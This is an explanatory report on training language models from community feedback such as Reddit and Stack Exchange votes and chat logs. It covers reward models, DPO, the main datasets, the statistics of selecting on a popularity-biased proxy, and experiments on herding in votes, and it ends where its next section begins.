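# Community feedback as scalable alignment supervision for language models, and where it fails

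## Community feedback and how it becomes a training signal

Community feedback consists of the judgments people make as they take part in a group or use a product. They vote on forum comments, correct a chatbot, tap a thumbs-down, or rate a fact-checking note. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need human judgments of text to train those models to behave well, and they have often paid people for them. Community feedback could supplement or replace that paid work, since people make these judgments anyway.

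The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) is a public collection of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment outscored the other. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. In one thread from the cooking forum r/askculinary, someone had about ten pounds of raspberries to take apart, down to the individual seeds, and was using tweezers. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that loosens the connective tissue in citrus fruit, and wondered whether a shorter soak would free raspberry seeds. Another explained that raspberry juice is a poor dye and that the stains on a dress would soon fade. The first reply scored 340 and the second 166, according to the copy of the record on DagsHub, a site that hosts datasets. The replies were posted two seconds apart, so neither had much of a head start.

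A model could learn from these votes at least that when somebody asks for a method, a reply proposing one is better than a reply about stains. A few hundred thousand sensible lessons like this might make it noticeably better at answering questions. But the reply about stains scored 166 points without answering any part of the question, so readers were evidently rewarding something besides help. The winning reply is also a guess, and an upvote does not record whether the voter had tried Pectinex on a raspberry. The Stanford researchers warn that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one.

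### From votes to a trained model

To use the thread, a developer stores the prompt (the raspberry question) and two responses as a preference pair, and marks the response that voters preferred. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual next step. The developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then trains it on many pairs. The result is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and produces a score that predicts how people would judge the response.

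The training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It converts two scores, a and b, into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model scores the Pectinex reply 1.2 and the stain reply 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a reader prefers the Pectinex reply. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result. The Pectinex reply won the vote, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the stain reply had won, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

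Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69%, so a high score doesn't prove that a response is good in absolute terms. Similarly, Lambert notes that the chosen response in a pair in the data can be wrong, as long as the other one was worse.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser raises the probability of responses that score well. A penalty, whose strength is usually written as β, grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. This limits over-optimisation, where the policy learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would not.

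Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It scores each response as β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the policy now gives the response divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. These implicit scores go into the Bradley-Terry loss. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the loss is again 0.37, and the optimiser lowers it by making the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

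DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but Lambert reports that it performs slightly worse in several controlled comparisons, possibly because the policy learns from text that earlier or different models wrote and never from its own current outputs. Forum data is an extreme case, since people wrote the comments. Plain DPO also gives every pair equal weight, so a win by 340 to 166 counts no more than a win by 12 to 11.

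### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment of a text, such as a vote, a rating, or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is a judgment that others infer from a user's behaviour, such as copying the answer, rephrasing the question, or leaving. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. For example, Scott and Roberts (2026) class even upvotes as implicit in *KARMA*, a study of models trained on Reddit scores.

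Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than behaviour, but many users never give any, while almost every interaction leaves some behavioural trace. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties in interpreting these traces. First, there are no definite negatives, because a satisfied user may not bother to copy an answer. Second, some kinds of response are copied more than others regardless of quality. People copy code more often than consoling messages, for example. Developers must also choose which behaviour to reward. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), researchers chose among a chatbot's candidate replies using signals such as whether the user's next messages were long or joyful. Some of the resulting chatbots beat the baseline overall, but each signal affected the chatbot's behaviour differently.

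### The supporters' case

Supporters of community feedback first point to its volume. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, work done largely at Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that conversation data grows with use, whereas annotated data grows with the labelling budget. They used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and gave some feedback on the previous answer, and the share reached 83% past the fifth turn. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so the feedback was overwhelmingly complaints and refinements. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) counted conversations instead of messages and found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of those they annotated by hand.

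Annotators compare answers to a question somebody else asked, whereas users asked the question themselves, know what the answer was for, and often find out whether it worked. Jin and colleagues emphasize this difference, which would matter a good deal if users noticed faults that a model could not find unaided. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests this by asking models to repair responses with planted faults, with and without feedback. Feedback that explained the fix let the models resolve roughly 9% to 32% more cases than they resolved alone. Feedback that only named the problem added 6% to 17%, and telling the models only that some problem existed added 3% to 10%. However, both the faults and the feedback were synthetic, and a real user's complaint may be vaguer or mistaken.

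Finally, no one will ever pay to label data for some groups. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, point out that a question about weight loss calls for different answers in a medical forum and a peer-support group. Their main example is support communities for people with eating disorders, where outside annotators may misjudge what is appropriate and asking members to label examples could re-traumatise them. Such communities already show what they accept by answering some posts and ignoring or removing others. Gerard and Volkova caution that acceptance is not endorsement and that this record of responses mostly reflects the members most able or willing to take part. Coordinated outsiders could also manipulate it.

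### Compared with paid annotators and AI judges

Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labeling the 385,000 pairs in the Stanford dataset would have cost at least $385,000 with human annotators and under $4,000 with an AI judge. Human annotation is also slow to arrange. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

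The money buys control. Annotators follow detailed written instructions, and they can compare two answers from the very model in training. Forum voters follow no such instructions and have usually never seen the model's output. (Chatbot users have, which is one reason to treat chat feedback separately from votes.)

AI-written feedback takes several forms. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to compare two responses, and its judgments replace human ones. Rubrics, which spread in 2025, are checklists that a model drafts for each prompt and a judge model uses to grade responses. They extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also lists models trained specifically as evaluators or critics.

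All this makes the argument from cost much weaker. Votes are free, while human annotations cost a dollar or more each, but an AI judge costs under a cent per judgment, follows instructions and can grade the policy's own output. A better argument for community feedback is that it may contain information that AI judges lack. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. For example, AI judges tend to favour their own writing. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* reports a comparison by The Economist of 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and their answers tended to show less moral diversity than the human ones.

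Community feedback, though, should not be assumed to have the low bias that Lambert's rule describes. The rule is about data that developers collect and filter with care, whereas vote totals depend partly on earlier votes, visibility and style. Reddit's users are also unrepresentative of the world's population. The Stanford researchers note that they are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

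Developers who accept rougher feedback may give up some accuracy. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compared casual user-style comments with careful reviewer-style critiques of the same answers, both written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Training on the casual comments brought average accuracy on a set of mathematics tests to 32.8%, which was 5.8 points above the untrained model but 2.5 points below the model trained on careful critiques. These users were simulated, and real users may give less helpful feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) drew feedback from actual chat logs and found that using its content helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

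Lambert reports that developers of the leading models treat human judgments as a competitive advantage, so they evidently still think these are worth paying for. *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) observes that they also keep most of them private. Public votes and shared chat logs therefore also appeal to researchers elsewhere because they can get access to them.

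### Two senses of "scalable"

Scott and Roberts call social media a "scalable alternative source of feedback", meaning that it provides a great deal of feedback. Jin and colleagues use "scalable" in much the same way. AI safety researchers often use the word to describe supervision that stays reliable when the model is more capable than the people judging it. A source of feedback can easily be scalable in the first sense but not the second.

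Collecting more votes does little to close the gap. If each voter's judgment is the true quality of an answer plus an error the whole crowd shares and an independent private error, averaging over n voters divides the variance of the private errors by n but leaves the shared error unchanged. For example, averaging the votes of a thousand cooks who have never used Pectinex can give a precise estimate of how plausible an answer about it sounds, but not of whether it is correct.

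*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users on the job, broadly advises that a system should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, abstain when a reaction is unclear, and mix in independently verified outcomes where they exist. Users can check whether a booking went through or a program runs, but most cannot check a legal argument in a field they do not know, so their approval of it is mainly evidence of how it reads.

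### Selecting on a biased score

Reward misspecification is a gap between what a reward measures and what its designers want. A small calculation shows how much damage a given gap does.

Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward is the voters' score, which is the sum of quality and popularity. Popularity here means the part of the score that comes from visibility, timing, earlier votes or crowd taste. It is also normally distributed, independent of quality, with a standard deviation of s. A policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

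The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who could select on quality directly would therefore gain 1.77. The proxy has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's proxy is on average 1.77 × √(1 + s²) above the mean. Of any such excess, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) is quality on average and the remainder is popularity. Multiplying out gives

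gain in quality = 1.77 / √(1 + s²)

gain in popularity = 1.77 × s² / √(1 + s²)

With equal spreads (s = 1), quality and popularity each rise by about 1.25. The developer loses about 30% of the attainable improvement in quality, which may be acceptable because the data is free. If popularity varies three times as much as quality (s = 3), quality rises by only 0.56 and popularity by about 5.0. The proxy rises by 2.5 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, so a developer who watches only the reward will think the second run went better, even though quality improved less.

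Independence is a generous assumption. Confident, simple or flattering answers may please a crowd and be less accurate for the same reason. If quality and popularity have a correlation of ρ, the gain in quality becomes

1.77 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

and this is negative whenever ρ is below −1/s.

| Spread of popularity (s) | Correlation (ρ) | Gain in quality | Gain in popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
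| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 5.0 |

With equal spreads, a negative correlation slows improvement but cannot reverse it. With a spread of 3, any correlation below about −0.33 makes the selected answer worse on average than one picked at random. Sampling more candidates then does more harm. With 64 candidates, the number that Jin and colleagues sample for each prompt, the quality loss in the last row grows from 0.33 to about 0.44.

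Picking the best of 16 is a simplification of RLHF. In RLHF, the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty is the starting model with each answer reweighted by exp(reward/β), as Lambert derives. If quality and popularity are normally distributed, this reweighting shifts their averages in the same ratio as picking the best of 16, which is 1 to 9 when s is 3 and the two are independent. A smaller β increases both shifts without changing the ratio.

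## Forum votes turned into preference labels

Anthropic was training models on forum votes as early as 2021. Its researchers needed comparisons between better and worse text. Task-specific datasets held thousands or tens of thousands of these, while public websites held millions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) therefore added a training stage called preference-model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). A language model first learned to tell better text from worse on public data, then trained on a small set of comparisons for the target task.

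### Anthropic's scoring rule

About 70% of the data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the one for programmers. Each answer received a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. The researchers then drew two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions that had no such pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

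Each extra point corresponds to roughly twice as many votes, so the asker's acceptance counts about as much as doubling the upvotes. That seems sensible, since the asker is often the only person who has tried the answer. The rounding is cruder, because answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3 and count as tied, while an answer with 11 scores 4 and beats the one with 10.

Reddit supplied another 1.1 million pairs. Each pair was two comment threads that differed only in the final comment, and the thread whose final comment had more upvotes counted as better. The researchers used only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they thought had good data. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where editors had reverted "suspected vandalism". In these pairs, the restored text counted as better.

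The extra training stage made models above about a billion parameters significantly more accurate when they then learned from only 500 task-specific pairs. It did not help smaller models. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. These results are averages over tests of summary quality, common-sense reasoning and ethical judgment, most of which look nothing like a programming forum.

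Training on the comparisons alone transferred poorly and was typically worse than skipping the stage. The stage worked only when the model was also trained to generate the better text. Askell and colleagues suspected that comparisons alone taught the model trivial cues, such as length.

The model did better when the researchers split each ranked pair into two separate training examples, one labeling the winner "good" and one labeling the loser "bad". Compared with training on ordinary ranked pairs, this raised accuracy by 5 points after later training on 500 task-specific pairs, and by 2 points after 5,000. Their explanation was that a model that has learned one forum's ranking must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained models on increasingly scrambled versions of it. Past a certain amount of scrambling,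 the pretrained models did worse than models without this pretraining. Votes from a community with sufficiently different tastes could presumably do the same kind of harm.

### Which forum transfers best

All of Anthropic's sources helped. Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team made a clearer comparison in *WorldPM*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, then tested how often each resulting reward model picked the right one of two responses. One test used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Another used questions with known answers, and a third, RewardBench, mixed chat, reasoning and safety.

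| Training data | Chatbot Arena choices (%) | Known answers (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| ArmoRM, an existing open reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

Among the forums, Stack Exchange scored highest in every column. Reddit's votes predicted what Chatbot Arena users like barely better than guessing, which would score about 50%. The most surprising result is that votes on mathematical answers alone taught the model about as much about general preferences as votes from the whole Stack Exchange network.

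Wang and colleagues then collected 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. More data made the models steadily better at spotting answers that were wrong, off-topic or incomplete. Larger models also improved at recognising correct answers to knowledge questions. However, more data did not clearly improve results on tests of subjective preference. The researchers attribute this to the models becoming more neutral about style as they grew, while some of those tests reward long or elaborate responses.

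Training on more votes made the model harder to fool with a well-written wrong answer, so the votes evidently taught it more than what was popular. In July 2025, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) described a version of this model as state of the art. That version had received further training on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a conventional preference dataset, so the votes were only the first stage of its preference training.

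### Removing the advantage of being first

Anthropic's rule took no account of when people posted. Early comments have longer to collect votes, so some of the winners in its data probably won by being early. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and three colleagues built, deals with this by comparing timestamps. It includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. (One line of the dataset's documentation gives the condition backwards, but the introduction and the field definitions agree on this version.)

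In DagsHub's copy of the raspberry thread, the winning Pectinex reply is the later of the two, so the pair is included. If it had arrived two seconds before the stain reply and received the same votes, the pair would have been excluded. With a gap this small, the rule's outcome is effectively random. The rule is more useful when the gap is an hour and the later comment has had to overtake an established one.

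A rough calculation shows how the Stanford rule reduces labelling errors. Suppose that the later comment's quality minus the earlier one's is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that being first is worth 0.5 on the same scale, and that nothing else affects scores. The later comment then scores higher only when it is better by more than 0.5, which happens in 31% of pairs. If a developer labelled every pair by score, 19% of the labels would be wrong, because in those pairs the later comment is better, but by less than 0.5. The Stanford rule keeps only the pairs in which the later comment scores higher, and all of their labels are correct. It discards the other 69%, most of which had correct labels, but forums have more than enough pairs.

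The timing rule doesn't correct for other influences on scores, including the tastes of the people voting. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a comment that gets a few early votes tends to attract more, whether it was posted early or late in the thread. The Pectinex reply may have been the better answer, or the first few readers may have happened to like it. The Stanford researchers acknowledge this and caution that models trained on the data may not carry over to settings where people vote without seeing the current score.

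Each question must also date from before 2023 and have a score of at least 10, and each comment must have a score of at least 2. The dataset excludes edited posts, as well as comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question. It draws on 18 subreddits, chosen because their members value helpful answers and the answers have some objective basis.

The number of pairs varies widely by subreddit. The engineering forum contributes the most, with 62,888. The cooking and baking forums together contribute 98,014, about a quarter of the total. r/askhistorians, the only forum mentioned as one where moderators expect answers to cite sources, contributes 3,541, less than 1%. A model trained on the full set will therefore learn much more about what home cooks upvote than about what historians accept as evidence.

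### How well models predict the votes

A reward model trained on all 18 subreddits picks the winning comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, and between 65% and 80% on individual subreddits. Size made little difference between Stanford's two released SteamSHP models, which were also trained on chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. The version with 3 billion parameters reached 72.8%, and the version with 780 million reached 72.0%.

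Accuracy depends heavily on the test pairs, because lopsided votes are easier to predict than close ones. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for different score ratios, and suggest training on fewer, clearer pairs. In their cooking experiment, they used only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs per post. This improved accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and did no real harm above that. The raspberry pair, at 2.05, would just qualify for training. The limit per post matters because a thread with 50 comments can generate up to 1,225 pairs, and a model can memorise comments that recur in so many of them.

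The evidence on transfer between subreddits is less encouraging. The Stanford documentation warns that a model trained on votes from a cooking forum will do poorly on votes from a forum about cars, though it gives no figure. *ComPO* (2024) is consistent with this warning, since its reward models predicted Reddit preferences better when given the subreddit each question came from.

The Stanford and Qwen findings concern different tests, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Stanford's warning is about predicting another crowd's votes, including its habits and tastes. The Qwen model, trained on mathematics votes alone, became a good general reward model, but its benchmarks largely test whether a model can recognise a wrong or irrelevant response. Votes could well teach that general skill without teaching what car enthusiasts like. The Qwen model was also larger and had far more data,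 and Stack Exchange may have better votes than Reddit.

The documentation also advises against using the data to reduce harm. The dataset's compilers avoided toxic material, so the data contains few examples of what a model should refuse to write.

Researchers still use the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a model on four of its subreddits and evaluates it with SteamSHP. This is somewhat circular because SteamSHP was trained on the same votes. A higher score shows that the model has moved closer to what those subreddits upvote, but not that its answers are better.

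### Preferences from text without votes

Most text on the web has no useful vote count. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use it anyway, which they call PUGC. They start from the idea that someone who writes a review or a blog post is usually answering a question that readers might have. The method has four steps:

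1. A language model reads the text and writes a question that it might answer. A post about mending a bicycle might become a request for instructions.
2. The same model checks that the text contains enough information to answer the question, and discards the question if not.
3. The policy writes several responses. A judge model scores each one, using the original text as a reference answer.
4. The best and worst responses become a preference pair for DPO or a similar method.

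The researchers applied this to 60,000 texts and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. Before this training, the model's win rate was 17.1%. Ordinary DPO, using prompts from UltraFeedback and the same judge without reference texts, raised it to 26.6%, while PUGC raised it to 35.9%. On a weaker starting model, PUGC's lead over ordinary DPO was only 2 points.

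In a control where the judge scored responses without seeing the original text, the win rate was 31.1%. So about half of PUGC's 9.4-point lead over ordinary DPO came from the questions, and the other half from the reference texts. When the judge received a random text as its reference, the win rate fell to 16.7%, much lower than with no reference and slightly below the untrained model, so the judge was using the text it was given.

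The choice of judge mattered even more. PUGC's judge, Prometheus, was trained to grade against reference answers. Replacing it with Skywork, a reward model that scored very well on RewardBench, lowered the win rate to 16.1%. Most of PUGC's performance thus depends on an AI judge that can use the text properly.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on book reviews from a single community, Goodreads. It beat the general version by 7 percentage points on questions about books, again with GPT-4 Turbo judging. But PUGC left the model worse than before at school mathematics and coding, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of suitable text and to the judge's weakness in these subjects. On a safety test, the PUGC model did about as well as the untrained one. Adding 1,000 unsafe responses to the source texts lowered the average only slightly, to 71.5%, compared with 71.9% for the untrained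 model.

PUGC does not convey a community's judgment, because nobody in it votes on, corrects or rates anything. The "preference" is an author's choice of what to write, and there is no evidence that readers agreed with it. Much of the corpus is also not user-generated in the usual sense, since it includes general web pages, computer code and an existing set of instructions for training models. PUGC is better described as a useful way to give an AI judge something to check answers against.

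### Successors in 2026

*LLUMI* (2026) uses votes to help train a model to write supportive replies to people in Reddit's mental health communities. Its first round of DPO uses 4,390 pairs, and its second uses human evaluations. Some of the pairs set a higher-scoring comment against a lower-scoring one. Others set the top two human comments against a reply from the model itself, which is always labeled as worse. No community member judged the model's replies, so these labels rest on an assumption that the human comments are better.

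Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a much larger collection in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments. The judgments include votes from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Stack Exchange's mathematics site, as well as decisions by editors and prize juries. To test how much of what people prefer can be put into words, they compared a model trained directly on the judgments with one given only scores on written criteria. Other models had proposed the criteria and graded the texts against them.

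For stories on r/WritingPrompts, the directly trained model ranked a well-received story above a poorly received one about 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the written criteria. Correcting for up to 70 cues unrelated to quality lowered the direct model's figure by about 5 points, so those cues explain some of the gap but not all of it. Across the whole collection, community votes were harder to capture in written criteria than expert curators' choices were.

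This is some of the best evidence that votes contain information an AI judge with a checklist would miss, though a developer may not want all of that information. On the mathematics site, automatic checks of correctness predicted which answer the asker would accept barely better than chance, while written criteria such as a clear argument with no gaps did better. The checks were imperfect, and several answers to a question may all be correct. Still, a model trained on acceptances would learn a good deal about exposition but perhaps not much about whether the mathematics is right.

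### Whether the supply will last

The argument for using forum votes depends on their being plentiful, and the best of them have come from Stack Exchange. But people have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (PPC Land, 2026) shows how quickly this happened, using figures from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
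|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, programmers have been able to ask a chatbot instead of posting on the site. Moderation alone is unlikely to explain the collapse in questions, because complaints about hostile moderation predate ChatGPT and the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022.

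Anthropic's method took at most one pair from each question. At the 2026 rate of about 21,000 questions a year, Stack Overflow would need about 275 years to produce 5.8 million pairs, even if every question drew two answers with different scores. This estimate overstates the shortage because it leaves out other Stack Exchange sites, as well as new answers and votes on old questions. Even so, new programming questions seem unlikely to yield a second dataset like the 2021 one.

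The questions that remain may be more valuable individually. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, the early decline was concentrated in common questions. Seven months after ChatGPT's launch, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023, though most of the collapse came later. A chatbot is least likely to answer novel questions correctly, so feedback on them would improve it most. But they probably attract fewer people who can judge the answers, which makes each vote total noisier.

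Stack Overflow still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers under licences that permit reuse. That should be plenty for teaching a model to recognise poor answers in general, but it will help less and less with programming tools released since 2023. Reddit's archive is harder to obtain. The company sells access to its data, which brought in $36 million in one recent quarter, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly training on that data without authorisation.

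It can also be unclear whether a person wrote a new forum post. Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023 over the site's policy on AI-generated content. A human vote on an AI-written answer is still a human judgment, and it could be more useful than a vote on a person's answer because it concerns the kind of text that the model being trained produces. But AI-written posts are a problem for methods that depend on human authorship. If a chatbot wrote the top comment in a support forum, *LLUMI*'s procedure would teach a model to prefer one machine's reply to another's and record this as a preference for human support. PUGC would grade answers against a chatbot's text as if it contained a person's knowledge. The Stanford questions all date from before 2023, so few of the replies can have come from ChatGPT, but developers collecting votes today can't assume the same.

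## How earlier votes, visibility and style distort votes

A comment that gets votes early usually ends with a high score, but the early votes may not be the cause, since good comments attract votes both early and late. To learn whether one vote causes others, researchers have to vote on randomly chosen comments and see what happens to them.

### One random vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor did this between December 2010 and May 2011, on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. The researchers gave 4,049 comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote right after they were posted, and left the other 95,290 alone. Readers, unaware of the added votes, then rated the comments 308,515 times.

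The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. The upvoted comments finished with scores 25% higher on average, which is less than a point because the average comment received only about three ratings. But MIT News reports that the upvoted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, and a developer would pick such high-scoring comments as examples of good writing.

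A random downvote had no lasting effect on the score. It led some readers to add downvotes and others to add upvotes, apparently to correct a judgment that looked unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes would make more sense if people on this site already tended to vote positively.

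The extra upvote drew more votes to a comment, and it also seems to have made at least some people like the comment more. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers found little sign that the random votes attracted a different kind of voter, but the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users. A developer who looked at the share of votes that were positive, instead of the total, could correct for the added attention but not for a change in how people judged the comment.

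The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but the experiment did not detect it in economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result is mildly reassuring for anyone training on programming forums, but the 4,049 upvoted comments averaged fewer than 600 per topic, and an experiment of that size can easily miss a modest effect. The site did not sort comments by popularity, and the LessWrong post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* points out that the bias should be worse on sites that do.

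### Random votes on Reddit

Reddit sorts by popularity. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) tested how a single vote affects later scores there. Every two minutes, their program found the newest post and, after a random delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, they recorded the post's score and subtracted their own vote. A separate program did the same with new comments on posts that were gaining popularity.

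| Average change in final score | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant effect | −37.4% |

Reddit users did not vote downvoted comments back up. Glenski and Weninger suspect that many readers never saw them, because Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default and a single downvote can push a new comment below the cutoff in a busy thread. They also attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to better placement. If so, a vote can affect later votes by changing what people see, without changing any reader's opinion.

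The comment result is less reliable than the post result. The program was supposed to assign the three treatments with equal probability, which should have put about 32,000 comments in each group. Instead, 35,704 comments were upvoted, 31,830 were downvoted and 28,952 were left untouched. Chance could not plausibly produce differences that large, so something else affected the makeup of the groups, perhaps comments that disappeared before the final count. The three groups of posts, by contrast, differ in size by less than 2%.

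Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever the program did, but a post it upvoted was 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points than one it left alone. Delaying the upvote by an hour made little difference to its effect on posts, but an upvote that late had no significant effect on comments. The effect of upvotes on posts also varied by subreddit and was significant in only 22% of the 500 busiest.

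Reddit users do not seem to notice any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which users said other people's votes had little influence on their own.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tracked how the same songs gained popularity in eight separate groups. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

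Every song started with zero downloads in all eight worlds. If quality alone determined success, a song would have done about equally well in each world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the participants who saw no download counts.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a random order, with the counts beside them. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. In both versions, songs' fortunes differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did in that group. Both effects were stronger when the site sorted songs by popularity. (The second version drew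 a different crowd, 74% female compared with 36%, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.)

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people an inverted popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The median participant listened to just one song, so the counts may have worked largely by influencing which songs people chose to play. Forum readers also have to choose what to read when a thread has hundreds of comments. But nobody can rerun a Reddit thread seven more times to check whether Pectinex, which has 340 points in the raspberry thread, would usually win.

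### Two equal comments that end far apart

A simple model of voting shows how equally good comments can get very different scores. Suppose two such comments each start with 1 point, and each new voter upvotes one of them. The chance of choosing a comment equals its share of the points so far, so the first vote is equally likely to go to either. If comment A gets it, A leads 2 to 1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next vote. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to three quarters.

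After 100 votes, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, a standard result for a process called Pólya's urn. On average, the comment that finishes ahead has about 76 points and the other has about 26. The comment that got the first vote finishes ahead about 75% of the time.

In 67% of threads, one comment ends with at least twice the other's score. If voters ignored the scores and chose at random, this would happen in less than 0.1% of threads. A larger crowd doesn't help, since the chance of such a gap is still about 67% after 10,000 votes. The split among 100 voters influenced by the scores varies about as much as the split among three people who vote independently.

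In this model, the two-to-one rule from the Stanford researchers' cooking experiment would keep two thirds of the pairs of equally good comments, and the labels on those pairs would be meaningless.

The model probably overstates the effect, because it makes a comment's advantage grow in proportion to its lead. Suppose instead that the leading comment is always 32% more likely than its rival to get the next vote, a figure loosely borrowed from Muchnik. After 1,000 votes, the scores would typically be about 570 and 430, and a two-to-one rule would discard almost every such pair. The rule's value therefore depends on whether a bigger lead brings a bigger advantage, as it probably does on a site that sorts comments by score and hides the lowest.

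### Blind votes and the pull of style

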